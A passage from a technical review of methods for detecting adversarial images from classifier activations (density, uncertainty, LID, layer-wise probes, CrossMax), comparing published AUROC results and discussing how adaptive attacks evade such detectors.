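Feinman and colleagues had reported similar figures nine years earlier for a detector that combines kernel density with dropout uncertainty (the variation in the output when random units are switched off). They attacked only test images that the network classified correctly. They used FGSM and two versions of BIM, one that stops at the first wrong label (BIM-A) and one that runs far past it (BIM-B). They also used JSMA, which finds the pixels that most favour a chosen wrong class and changes a few of them drastically, and the L0 version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which limits the number of changed pixels. The table shows the combined detector's AUROC on three datasets.

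| | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | Carlini–Wagner (L0) | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.906 | 0.972 | 0.821 | 0.981 | 0.979 | 0.926 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 0.722 | 0.811 | 0.954 | 0.915 | 0.922 | 0.855 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.890 | 0.821 | 0.999 | 0.913 | 0.928 | 0.902 |

The logistic regression that combined the two scores was trained on adversarial inputs from the same attacks used to test it, which made detection easier. But the detector had to accept noisy images as well as clean ones, which made its task harder than Armenta's.

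FGSM, the crudest attack, was the hardest to detect on CIFAR-10. Someone building a detector therefore can't rely on how well attacks fool classifiers to predict which ones the detector will miss.

The two versions of BIM follow the same steps and differ only in when they stop. On CIFAR-10, BIM-A lowered the density of 76% of the images compared with their originals and raised the uncertainty of 83%. BIM-B lowered the density of 99% but raised the uncertainty of only 4%. The 4% figure makes sense if BIM-B pushes images deep into the wrong class, where switching off a few units no longer changes the network's answer. The network would then be more certain about the attacked image than about the original.

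A detector that treats high uncertainty as suspicious would thus accept nearly all the BIM-B images. The trained detector avoided this error because it had seen such images and could learn that low uncertainty indicated an attack. Ma and colleagues later tested detectors that used only uncertainty on CIFAR-10. A detector trained on BIM-B images detected them with an AUROC of 0.973, but one trained on the one-step attack FGM, which is closely related to FGSM, had an AUROC of 0.027 on BIM-B images. The two figures add up to 1 because the score was equally informative both times and only its direction had changed. A builder therefore can't choose the right direction without knowing which attack to expect.

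### Two tests of density that disagree

Carlini and Wagner tested the density score on its own against the version of their attack that minimises straight-line distance (L2). The score detected the attack on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10. They also compared the density of each test image with that of the closest adversarial input they could find, and the adversarial input had the higher density in 80% of cases.

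This result limits what any density threshold could achieve on those images. If the adversarial input has a higher density than its original, a threshold that rejects it also rejects the original. The detector can reject the adversarial input and accept the original only in the other 20% of cases, so the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most 20 percentage points. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector would catch no more than 25% of the attacks.

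Feinman and colleagues had found nearly the opposite. On CIFAR-10, 92% of their Carlini–Wagner inputs had a lower density than the originals. The two experiments differed in several ways at once:

- *The attack.* The L0 version changes few pixels but changes them a lot. Its average L2 size on CIFAR-10 was 2.70, while the L2 version needed only about 0.17 on Carlini and Wagner's undefended network. If both groups used the same pixel scale, the first change was 16 times as large.
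- *The network.* Feinman and colleagues used a plain 12-layer network with 82.6% accuracy. Carlini and Wagner used a ResNet with 91.5% accuracy.
- *The bandwidth.* The best value differs from one network to another.

Experiments by Ma and colleagues suggest that the size of the change to the pixels is not the whole explanation, although a smaller change might disturb the features less. They ran Carlini and Wagner's own code, apparently in the L2 version, against a 12-layer network much like the one in the original density paper. Density detected the attack with an AUROC of 0.914, and with 0.912 when the detector was trained only on FGM, so both attacks shifted density in the same direction. Since FGSM had lowered the density of most CIFAR-10 images in the original experiments, the L2 attack probably lowered it here too.

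That leaves the network and the bandwidth as likely contributors, but none of the three papers changed one factor at a time, so the cause is still unknown. Two laboratories got opposite results with the same score on the same dataset, so for a builder, a published AUROC is no substitute for testing the score on their own network.

Carlini and Wagner also tested dropout uncertainty separately. It caught 75% of their L2 attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, where the density score was weaker. The combined detector's good results on CIFAR-10 are therefore not good evidence for the density score, the half that uses the last hidden layer.

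### The rise and fall of local intrinsic dimensionality

The LID score at first did better than detectors based on density and uncertainty. Ma and colleagues compared them with their all-layer LID detector on the same networks and attacks. The table shows their AUROC values on CIFAR-10. The last row is for an LID detector trained only on FGM attacks.

| | FGM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | Carlini–Wagner |
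|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.649 | 0.684 | 0.987 | 0.858 | 0.914 |
| Density and uncertainty | 0.704 | 0.813 | 0.989 | 0.889 | 0.938 |
| LID | 0.824 | 0.825 | 0.998 | 0.959 | 0.989 |
| LID, trained on FGM only | 0.824 | 0.823 | 0.916 | 0.899 | 0.933 |

LID also had the highest AUROC for every attack on MNIST and SVHN. The last row looked especially promising because a detector trained on one crude attack detected four others. Ma and colleagues took this as a sign that different attacks lead to regions with similar dimensional properties.

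They then tested an attacker who knew about the detector. They attacked 1,000 images per dataset using Carlini and Wagner's objective with an added penalty for high LID at the logits. When the detector used all layers, the attack failed every time. When it used only the logits, the attack failed on 100% of MNIST images, 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of SVHN images. They concluded that adding LID to the attacker's objective did not make detection harder.

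The failure rates are too high to support that conclusion. The objective penalised large changes to the image but did not forbid them, so an attacker could turn a picture of a cat into an ordinary picture of a dog, which the network would label "dog" and the detector would usually accept. Such solutions exist, so when an attack finds none, the search method is at fault. One likely reason is that the gradient of LID only describes small movements relative to the current nearest neighbours, so it becomes misleading once those neighbours change.

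A simpler attack could bypass the detector without the attacker knowing about it. The original tests set κ, the required margin in Carlini and Wagner's attack, to 0. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) cite an earlier demonstration that attacks with a larger κ could bypass the same detector. They asked whether training on such attacks would fix it.

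The tests used the networks and detector settings from the original work. Each detector was trained on the same attack and κ that it would face, which gave the defender a large advantage. The table shows the results for the L2 attack on CIFAR-10. In the last two columns, a single detector was trained on all five values of κ together.

| κ | AUROC, same κ | Attacks detected | AUROC, mixed κ | Attacks detected |
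|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.991 | 89% | 0.842 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.939 | 65% | 0.832 | 43% |
| 20 | 0.832 | 43% | 0.822 | 43% |
| 30 | 0.829 | 43% | 0.820 | 44% |
| 40 | 0.829 | 40% | 0.821 | 42% |

The first row reproduces the original success. At κ = 20, however, the detector missed more than half the attacks, even though it was trained on that setting. Mixed training did not help at high κ and halved the detection rate at κ = 0. A plausible explanation is that a logistic regression can use only one fixed weighting of the layers, and no single weighting suits both weak and strong attacks. Lu and colleagues do not report false positive rates with these detection rates, so the AUROC column is safer to compare.

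The elastic-net attack, which also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes, was harder to detect even at κ = 0. On CIFAR-10 the AUROC was 0.822 or 0.939, depending on how the attacker chose among the successful candidates, compared with 0.991 for the L2 attack.

Lu and colleagues also made adversarial images on one network and tested them on another, protected by an LID detector. On MNIST with κ = 40, the L2 attack fooled the second network on 95% of images, and the detector flagged only 36% of all the images. On CIFAR-10 the detector flagged just 18%, but the network still classified 84% of the images correctly, so most of them were not adversarial for that network. The published rates imply that, among the images that did fool the network, the detector flagged about 35% on MNIST and about 38% on CIFAR-10, which is still low but about twice the overall CIFAR-10 rate.

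High LID was therefore specific to certain attacks at certain settings. The detector trained only on FGM performed well, but that test did not show this limitation because all five attacks used settings close to their defaults.

### Larger models and vision transformers

More recent work has tested these scores on larger models, mostly as baselines for new methods. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) tested LID and Papernot and McDaniel's nearest-neighbour method on DenseNet-121, a classifier for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The nearest-neighbour method reached an AUROC of 0.892 against FGSM, 0.780 against PGD and 0.689 against Carlini and Wagner's attack.

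LID's performance depended heavily on which attacks it was trained on. It detected PGD with an AUROC of 0.981 when PGD was among them, but only 0.526, barely above chance, when it was not. Ma and colleagues had found that LID could recognise new attacks on CIFAR-10, but that ability did not carry over. Even after training on Carlini and Wagner's attack, LID reached an AUROC of only 0.588 against it, compared with 0.989 in the original paper.

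Size alone does not explain the weak results. On CIFAR-10, with a 110-layer ResNet, the nearest-neighbour method scored between 0.512 and 0.616 on five attacks, worse than on ImageNet. LID reached 0.680 against PGD when trained on that attack. Both methods draw on several layers, so these figures do not test the last hidden layer directly. Both are also baselines in a paper that proposes a rival detector, and researchers rarely tune a baseline as carefully as their own method. Even with these caveats, the gap between 0.5 or 0.6 here and 0.9 for nearest neighbours on AlexNet is large enough to matter.

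For vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, the most relevant evidence comes from CLIP. This model maps images and captions to vectors in the same space, and it classifies an image by comparing its vector with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog". The image vector corresponds to h(x), and the caption vectors correspond to the rows of W.

In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) compared this image vector with a set of general descriptions unrelated to the classes. They summarised the similarities in a few dozen numbers and trained a small network on these to tell clean images from attacked ones. On CIFAR-10, with the ViT-B/16 transformer and PGD attacks, a version using only the original image's vector reached an AUROC of 0.972 and detected 87% of attacks at a 5% false positive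 rate. Adding the vectors of slightly shifted or blurred copies raised these figures to 0.987 and 93%.

The last layer of a transformer can carry a strong signal, at least for a detector trained on the attack. When the full detector was trained on PGD and tested on four other attacks, its AUROC ranged from 0.90 to nearly 1 across three datasets and three models. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested the standard distance scores on the same vectors, but only against attackers who took the detector into account, so those results don't show how well the scores separate clean inputs from ordinary attacks.

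Their tests include the classifier's own confidence (its largest class probability) as a baseline, which many papers leave out. With ViT-B/16 and PGD, confidence alone separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.900 on CIFAR-10, 0.674 on STL-10 (another set of photographs in ten classes) and 0.994 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. On Tiny-ImageNet, confidence beat the full detector on four of the five attacks. A high AUROC from h(x) therefore doesn't by itself show that the features contain information missing from the output. Showing this also requires a comparison with the confidence baseline on the same images.

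Signals outside the last layer can also identify attacks on transformers. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Protego* that adversarial images change which regions a transformer attends to. They trained a detector whose AUROC exceeded 0.95 for each of six attacks on pretrained models.

### What the separation depends on

Separation depends on the dataset, and results on MNIST are a particularly poor guide to results on other datasets. Carlini and Wagner think the density score works on MNIST because it is close to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which already resists attacks on handwritten digits well. They also traced another detector's success on MNIST to the blank margins around the digits, where pixels are almost always exactly zero in the originals and attacks make them slightly positive. This difference vanished on CIFAR-10. That detector used pixels rather than activations, but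 differences in activations between clean and attacked images can also come from a quirk of the dataset.

How far an attack moves the logits depends largely on when it stops. Armenta measured this movement for six attacks on ImageNet classifiers. DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner's attack and Square, which searches at random without gradients, stop when the label changes and move the logits little. PGD and a variant with automatic step sizes use the whole permitted change and move the logits much further. FGSM falls in between. This grouping held across six network designs. FGSM and PGD had the same pixel limit of 8/255, so attacks with equal pixel limits can differ in strength in the feature space.

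Detection does not always become easier as attacks push the input further past the boundary. It did between the two versions of BIM in tests by Ma and colleagues, where the AUROC of density rose from 0.684 for BIM-A to 0.987 for BIM-B on CIFAR-10, and from 0.772 to 0.996 on SVHN. But raising κ in Carlini and Wagner's attack also pushes the input further past the boundary, and LID became worse at detecting that attack as κ rose.

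Both can be true if, as in the two-dimensional example, the suspicion score falls and then rises as the attack gets stronger. BIM-B keeps adding changes without minimizing their size. On CIFAR-10 its average L2 change was more than four times that of BIM-A, so it may well overshoot. Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest change that achieves a given margin, and a moderate κ may leave the input among ordinary members of the wrong class. Nobody in these studies traced the features closely enough to confirm this explanation, but it fits the results better than distance alone does.

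A builder can test how well a detector separates clean inputs from an attack by running the attack at many strengths, from the weakest that causes a wrong label to far stronger ones, and plotting the true positive rate against strength at a fixed false positive rate. The lowest point on that curve is more informative about the detector than an average over sixteen attacks at their default settings.

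## Choosing between the last hidden layer and earlier layers

No score computed from last-layer features could reject the central point in the two-dimensional example, because its features matched those of ordinary members of the wrong class. Its activations in earlier layers might still differ from theirs, since the objective of a standard attack targets only the network's output and doesn't make earlier activations fit the wrong class. But earlier layers separate the classes less well, so it is harder to say what activations an ordinary dog picture should produce there.

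### Where the wrong class appears

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, tested how deep into a network an attacked image keeps its original class. They fine-tuned ResNet-152, a very deep image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They then kept the network fixed and trained a linear probe on each layer, which is a linear classifier that predicts the class from that layer's activations. Finally, they attacked the full network on 128 images, with an L∞ limit of 8/255.

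In early and middle layers, the probes were almost as accurate on attacked images as on clean ones. Their accuracy collapsed and the probability of the attacker's chosen class rose only in the very last layers. If the network labelled an attacked dog picture "car", most of the probes would still have labelled it "dog".

Attacking a probe directly reduced its accuracy to zero, but probes at other depths lost much less accuracy. The layers formed roughly three groups (early, middle and late), and an attack on one group had little effect on the other two. Earlier layers can therefore be used to detect an attack that targets only the output, but none of the attacked layers was robust on its own.

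*Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer*, a NeurIPS 2024 workshop paper, reports the same two effects. It also used ResNet-152 on CIFAR-10, so it provides little evidence about whether they occur in other networks. *FDA* (2019) reconstructed images from a network's activations and found that the reconstruction from a PGD image closely resembled the one from the clean original. But the paper's new attack, which disrupts the features directly, removed much of the original image's information from the later layers. Whether that information survives therefore depends on the attacker's objective.

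A simple detector could reject an input whenever a middle-layer probe and the network give different labels, but its false positive rate can be high. If the network is right on 92% of clean images and the probe on 80%, then the network is right and the probe wrong on at least 12% of clean images, and the detector rejects all of these. Moving the probe to a later layer makes it more accurate, but also brings it closer to the layers whose activations the attack changes.

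### Abnormal activations from the first block onwards

Other experiments seem to place the problem in the early layers instead. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) split image classifiers into six modules. They reset some modules and retrained them on adversarial inputs while keeping the others fixed. On CIFAR-10, retraining the early modules made the network much harder to attack, but retraining only the late ones did not.

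The reverse experiment gave a matching result. When the first two modules of a network trained on adversarial inputs throughout were retrained on clean images, the network lost its robustness, while its accuracy on clean images barely changed. In a ResNet-18, most of the benefit of adversarial retraining came from the first seven layers. The middle modules also mattered on ImageNet, but the only network tested there was a ResNet-50, with a less compute-intensive form of adversarial training.

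They also compared the activations of clean and attacked images in a ResNet-50 by sampling activation vectors from 1,000 images and plotting them with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. The two groups already differed after the first block. After the fourth and last block they hardly overlapped, so the activations of the attacked images did not resemble those of any ordinary class.

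### How far the findings conflict

A probe and a plot of activations measure different things, which explains much of the apparent conflict. A probe for ten classes, like the output layer, responds to at most ten directions, so changes in other directions don't affect it.

For example, an early layer might have two units. On the first, dogs average 3 and cats average −3, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. On the second, both average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If an attack moves a dog's activations from (3, 0) to (2.5, 0.6), a probe that uses the first unit still confidently predicts "dog". But the squared Mahalanobis distance from the dog mean is 0.5² + (0.6/0.1)² = 36.25, far above the 5% threshold of 5.99. The activations are therefore abnormal for a dog, even though they fit the dog class better than the cat class.

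The two papers also seem to disagree about which layers to repair. If attacks fool only the last layers, retraining those layers should help, but Siddiqui and Breuel found that it did not. In the probe experiments, the middle layers stayed accurate because the attack was aimed elsewhere, and their accuracy fell to zero once they became the target. Retraining may fail for a similar reason, since an attacker can target the retrained late layers with a new attack, and the unchanged early layers still let small pixel changes through. The weakness may therefore start in the early layers even if the wrong class does not appear until later ones.

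The remaining disagreement is about how abnormal the early activations are. Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, measured this at several depths of a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet. For each chosen layer, they trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, on the activations from clean images. A large reconstruction error meant that an input's activations were unusual at that layer. The layer after the first block was the most informative for FGSM images. Images from DeepFool, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack remained mixed with clean images for several layers, and the last blocks were the most informative for them.

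Siddiqui and Breuel also mainly used PGD, but they saw a difference after the first block. They used different networks, and they supported this finding with plots and gave no detection rates. t-SNE can also make groups look further apart than they are. For attacks more subtle than FGSM, the evidence for a strong signal is therefore better for the late layers than for earlier ones.

Wójcik and colleagues explain the signal in late layers by noting that each layer can enlarge a difference between two inputs, and that these increases multiply over many layers. The argument is incomplete because natural differences between images can grow in the same way, and a detector needs the attack's effect to grow faster.

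Yun and colleagues compared each clean image with an altered copy, computing the average squared difference in activations at every layer and the factor by which it grew from one layer to the next. They used harmless changes such as cropping, flipping and random noise to set a normal range for each factor. Across 12 combinations of network and dataset, at least one factor exceeded its range for 87.5% of attacked images, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. For attacked images, the largest factor made up an average of 70% of the sum of all the factors.

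So the abnormal growth tends to happen at a few layers, and someone building a detector without knowing which ones has a reason to monitor several. But measuring the growth requires the clean original image, which a detector never has. Some images from Carlini and Wagner's attack and from AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, also stayed within the normal range at every layer.

### One layer or several

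In the AlexNet comparison, the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector did only slightly better than the last hidden layer alone (0.937 against 0.918). Using every layer also doesn't guarantee good results. In tests by Lu and colleagues, the LID detector used all the layers and still missed more than half of the stronger Carlini–Wagner attacks.

The best choice of layers may also depend on the score. In *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) report an earlier finding that LID and the Mahalanobis distance work best with all hidden layers, while Papernot and McDaniel's nearest-neighbour method works best with the last hidden layer alone.

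One possible reason is how these methods combine layers. The nearest-neighbour method counts the disagreeing neighbours at every layer and adds the counts with equal weight. Suppose that, at the last hidden layer, clean images average 1 disagreeing neighbour and attacked images average 20, both with a standard deviation of 5. At each of four earlier layers, both kinds of image average 50, with a standard deviation of 10. If the counts are independent and roughly Gaussian, the last layer's count alone gives an AUROC of about 0.996. Adding all five counts leaves the average gap at 19 but raises the standard deviation to √(5² + 4 × 10²) ≈ 20.6, so the AUROC drops to about 0.74.

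The LID and Mahalanobis detectors can avoid this problem because their logistic regression can give uninformative layers almost no weight. Training that regression requires adversarial examples, so someone who has only clean data must choose the layers another way.

Joining the raw activations of all layers into one list is even riskier, and it failed in Armenta's test. Early layers of image classifiers usually have many more activations than the last hidden layer, so they can dominate any distance computed over the whole list. This would explain a weak score, but not the below-chance results in that test. Computing a separate score for each layer at least prevents layers from dominating just because they are larger.

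Another option is to make the earlier layers more useful. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) attached small auxiliary networks to intermediate layers to produce features that cluster more tightly by class. Both the nearest-neighbour method and another layer-by-layer detector improved when they used these features. This fits the idea that poor class separation limits detectors that use earlier layers.

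### Comparing an input's path with each class

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, used the change of class between layers both to detect attacks and to recover the original label. They first compute the average activation vector of each class c at each layer l, and scale it to length 1. Together, these averages μ_c^l form the class's "feature path". A new input with activations h^l has a cosine similarity to the path at each layer, and the method adds these up with weights ω_l:

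S_c = Σ_l ω_l (h^l · μ_c^l) / ‖h^l‖.

The detector takes the largest S_c over all classes and rejects the input if that value is below 0.6855. A clean dog picture should stay close to the dog path throughout. An attacked dog picture starts near the dog path but ends near another class's path, so it should match neither well. Sun and colleagues leave the last few layers out of this sum because features there gather so tightly around the class averages (an effect related to neural collapse) that even attacked images score highly.

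For example, suppose the sum covers four layers with a weight of ¼ each, and an attacked dog picture has these similarities:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog path | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Car path | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.61 |

The larger sum, 0.61, is below the threshold, so the detector rejects the image. The method then relabels it by a vote among selected middle layers, each voting for the class with the closest average. If the first three layers vote here, "dog" wins by two to one. In the experiments, layers 2, 3 and 4 voted. Accepted inputs keep the network's label.

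Sun and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 against AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with perturbations limited to 8/255. The method detected 80.3% of attacked images on a ResNet-20 and 82.8% on a ResNet-18. The table shows the percentage of images with the correct final label.

| | ResNet-20, clean | ResNet-20, attacked | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
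| Standard training | 92.0 | 4.9 | 92.2 | 4.9 |
| Adversarial training | 77.6 | 52.9 | 78.5 | 50.7 |
| Feature paths | 82.8 | 44.2 | 80.0 | 46.1 |

The paper gives no false positive rate, but we can calculate a lower limit from the table. The method can change a clean image's label only if the detector rejects the image. Clean accuracy on ResNet-20 fell by 9.3 percentage points, so the detector must have rejected at least 9.3% of clean images. The true figure is probably much higher, because the vote labels some rejected images correctly. For example, if the network was right on 90% of the rejected images and the vote on 60%, the detector must have rejected about 31% of clean images.

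The comparison with adversarial training also favours the new method. AutoPGD attacked only the classifier's output and ignored the detector and the vote. The adversarially trained network has neither, so an attack on its output targets the whole defence. Since Fort and Lakshminarayanan reduced a probe's accuracy to zero by attacking its layer, the new method's 44.2% could fall a long way if the attacker targeted layers 2, 3 and 4.

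Sun and colleagues set the threshold by maximizing the separation between clean and attacked images, and chose the voting layers by their accuracy on attacked images, although they say that their method uses no prior information about attacks. Their results still show that, after an ordinary attack, a builder can often recover the correct class from the middle layers without retraining the network.

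### Newer multi-layer detectors

The detector that Yun and colleagues built on their growth measurements requires only clean data. Its first part checks whether the earlier activations fit the last hidden layer. For each chosen earlier layer k, a small network R_k learns to reconstruct that layer's activations z_k from the feature vector h(x). The reconstruction error is

e_k(x) = ‖z_k(x) − R_k(h(x))‖².

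The first score combines the average error with a measure of how unevenly the errors are spread over the layers. Errors of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give a score of 0, while errors of 1, 1, 1 and 6 give about 1.03. The second score measures how much the prediction moves relative to the intermediate activations when the detector changes the image slightly. The detector converts both scores to a common scale using clean data, squares them and adds them. Squaring makes unusually low scores count as suspicious too, which is the precaution suggested earlier against attacks that push a score too far down.

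On CIFAR-10, the combined score reached an AUROC of 0.9985 against FGSM and 0.960 against Square. On ImageNet, it reached 0.976 against FGSM, above 0.999 against PGD and 0.912 against Carlini and Wagner's attack, where the nearest-neighbour method scored only 0.689. Since the second part also uses altered copies of the image, these results don't show how much of the improvement comes from the additional layers.

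In the CIFAR-10 test, the added networks have about 1.5 times as many parameters as the ResNet-110 classifier. An attacker who targeted the combined score fooled the classifier and the detector together on 77–79% of images, at a false positive rate of 5%.

*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida and Khan, 2026) represents the network's whole computation as a graph. Each node holds summary statistics for one channel or neuron, and the edges hold the weights that connect them. A graph neural network then classifies the graph as clean or adversarial. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, this detector had an AUROC of at least 0.994 on each of six attacks when it was trained on the same attack. At a 1% false positive rate, it detected between 89% and 99% of adversarial inputs.

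It also detected kinds of attack it hadn't been trained on. When it was trained only on attacks that use the classifier's gradients, its AUROC on attacks that don't use them was at least 0.997, and it did equally well in the reverse test. But the published rates in these transfer tests are consistent with a sample of 30 clean and 30 attacked images per attack. The attacks could also change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the usual limit of 8/255, which probably made them easier to detect.

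Ben Hmida and Khan did not compare the graph with a detector that uses only the last hidden layer, or test an attacker who knows about the graph. They measured 16 to 21 seconds per image to extract a graph, although they estimate 15 to 25 milliseconds elsewhere in the paper. If the measurements are right, the method suits later investigation better than live filtering. A detector that uses many layers can still be fast. The one that Wang and colleagues built with sentiment analysis tools treats the activations of successive layers like the words of a sentence, and takes less than 5 milliseconds per image.

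Vashagh and Razavi-Far adapted a multi-layer detector to a new classifier by keeping the part that relates the layers to one another and learning a new connection to the classifier. Across three datasets and three pairs of classifiers, this gave a higher overall AUROC than training a detector from scratch. With very little data from the new classifier, training from scratch did about as well.

### Combining the layers into a defence

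Fort and Lakshminarayanan went beyond detection by using the earlier layers to classify attacked images correctly. Averaging the logits of all the probes would not be enough, because an attacker could make one probe confident enough to outweigh the rest. Their alternative, CrossMax, subtracts each probe's largest logit from all of its logits, then subtracts each class's largest remaining value across the probes from that class's values. It then takes a value such as the median or the third highest for each class and predicts the class where this value is largest.

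Suppose three probes give these logits, and an attack has taken over the third:

| | Dog | Cat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Probe 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Probe 3 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Average | 2.7 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| CrossMax, with the median | 0 | −1 | −3 |

The average predicts "car", while CrossMax predicts "dog". To win under CrossMax, the attacker has to influence more than one probe.

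The full defence also gives the network several noisy copies of each image at different resolutions. On CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, these inputs alone gave a robust accuracy of 41%. Combining the layers raised it to 53%, and combining three such models raised it to 72%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the figures were 25%, 46% and 48%. The CIFAR-10 results come from 128 images and have a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which is smaller than the gains from using several layers.

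Those gains did not hold under stronger attacks. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained models with the published code and got similar results, with robust accuracies of 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Attacks designed for this defence then reduced these accuracies to 11% and 14%. The defence had mostly hidden useful gradients from the standard attacks, a problem known as gradient masking, and CrossMax was one of the causes.

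These figures are corrected. Fort discovered that a bug in the first version of the evaluation, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, allowed changes up to ten times larger than the limit. Even with the correct limit, Zhang and colleagues could usually find one small change that defeated the combined prediction, although attacking a single layer had left most of the others intact.

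## Testing the detector against an attacker who knows it

Like the CrossMax defence, a detector can do well against standard attacks and fail against one designed to evade it. Tests with attackers who don't know about the detector measure how well it recognises adversarial images when nobody has tried to hide the signal. Once the detector is in use, attackers have a reason to hide the signal. The signal works as a defence only if hiding it is impossible or takes more effort than the attack is worth, and only a test with an attacker who knows about the detector can measure that.

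### One image with another image's features

*Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016) showed how much control an attacker has over h(x), the year before Feinman and colleagues proposed the density score. The attack does not use labels. It starts with a source image, such as a car, and a guide image from another class, such as a dog. It then searches for an image that still looks like the car but has nearly the same activations as the dog at a chosen layer. In most of the tests, no pixel value could change by more than 10 of the 255 brightness steps, which is hard for a person to see.

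The main experiments used CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet with 4,096 units in its last hidden layer. For 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs, the network never gave the altered image the label of its source, and in 95 cases it gave it the label of the guide. In feature space, the distance from the altered image to the guide averaged 12% of the original distance between source and guide. The altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours in 71% of pairs, and in between 72% and 91% of pairs on five other networks. A detector that checks the labels of nearby training images would therefore find little evidence of the attack.

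Sabour and colleagues also tested whether the altered features looked unusual among the features near them. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to the guide's neighbours, and the altered features matched it well. Features from an attack that only tries to change the label were a poor match for their own neighbours.

The consequence for detection is clearest if the match is perfect. Let g be a clean guide image and x′ the altered image, with h(x′) = h(g). For any score s that depends only on the feature vector,

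s(h(x′)) = s(h(g)).

The detector must then accept both images or reject both. This is true whether it uses the density, the Mahalanobis distance, the neighbour count or a neural network trained on feature vectors, however many attacks the network's training data include. If the attacker picks guides at random from clean images, a detector with a 5% false positive rate rejects about 5% of the altered images, which is no better than chance. The attacker has made the distribution Q equal to P, so the total variation distance between them is 0.

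Real matches are only approximate, so one that looks close in Euclidean distance could still trigger a Mahalanobis detector. Suppose the source and guide are 20 units apart and the attack leaves a gap of 2.4. If that gap lies in a direction where clean features have a variance of 10, it adds about 2.4²/10 ≈ 0.6 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. If it lies in a direction with a variance of 0.01, it adds about 576. But an attacker who knows the score doesn't have to match a particular guide. They can use any feature vector that produces the wrong label and a score below the threshold, which usually gives them many more options.

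The method succeeded on some small images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, but others needed changes so large that traces of the guide became visible. On a network fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles, the search often failed to get close to the guide at the last hidden layer. The evidence for near-complete control of h(x) therefore comes mainly from large photographs, where the attacker has far more pixels to adjust.

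The argument also applies only to scores computed from h alone. When Sabour and colleagues reconstructed images from the activations at different depths, the reconstructions from early layers still resembled the source, while those from late layers resembled the guide. A detector that compares layers could detect this mismatch, unless the attacker also takes those layers into account.

### What a sound test reports

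A report on a test against an attacker who knows the detector should state whether the attacker knew the classifier's weights, the detector's formula and threshold, and the data used to build the detector. It should also give the false positive rate and the perturbation limit, because an attacker with no limit can substitute an ordinary image of another class. For attacks that search for the smallest successful change instead of working within a limit, the report should give both the distortion needed to fool the classifier while evading the detector and the distortion needed to fool the classifier alone.

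Carlini and Wagner ask researchers who propose a detector to report at least the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, test on more than MNIST, and publish their code. They had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they examined because no public code was available, even after they contacted the authors.

An attack succeeds only if the same image fools the classifier and passes the detector. Suppose an attacker tries 100 images, 90 of them fool the classifier, and the detector rejects 60 of those 90. The detector has caught 67% of the adversarial inputs that fooled the classifier, but 30% of all attempts still succeeded. The second figure is more useful to the system's owner because it also accounts for the attempts that failed to fool the classifier.

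A detector may seem robust only because the attacker searched badly. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on dropout uncertainty took the detector into account, but the detector still caught 60% of the images. They traced the poor search to the way they had combined the goals of fooling the classifier and evading the detector. A revised attack fooled the defence 98% of the time.

A tester can check for this problem by raising the perturbation limit step by step. When the limit is large enough to turn any image into an accepted image of another class, an attack that works properly should succeed almost every time. If its success rate levels off well below 100%, the attack is faulty, and its failures at smaller limits are little evidence of how robust the detector is.

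### The price of beating the density score

Carlini and Wagner tested the density score against an attacker who knew about it, using MNIST, the dataset where the score had worked against an unaware attacker. The attacker had to alter a digit so that the network gave it a chosen wrong label and its density was at least as high as that of the median training image. A threshold strict enough to reject such digits would also reject about half of the training data.

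The attack succeeded, and the detector accepted the altered images, but the changes had to be larger than those needed to fool the undefended network. The mean L2 distortion rose 86%, from 2.05 to 3.81. For a 784-pixel image, the typical change per pixel rose from about 7% of the brightness range to about 14%, at which point people begin to notice that something is wrong with the digits.

The table compares this detector with others in the same study. All figures are mean L2 distortions for an attacker who knows the detector.

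| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.05 | 0.17 |
| Extra output class for adversarial inputs | 2.26 | below 0.18 |
| Second network that reads the image | 2.31 | below 0.18 |
| Second network that reads an inner layer | not tested | 0.23 |
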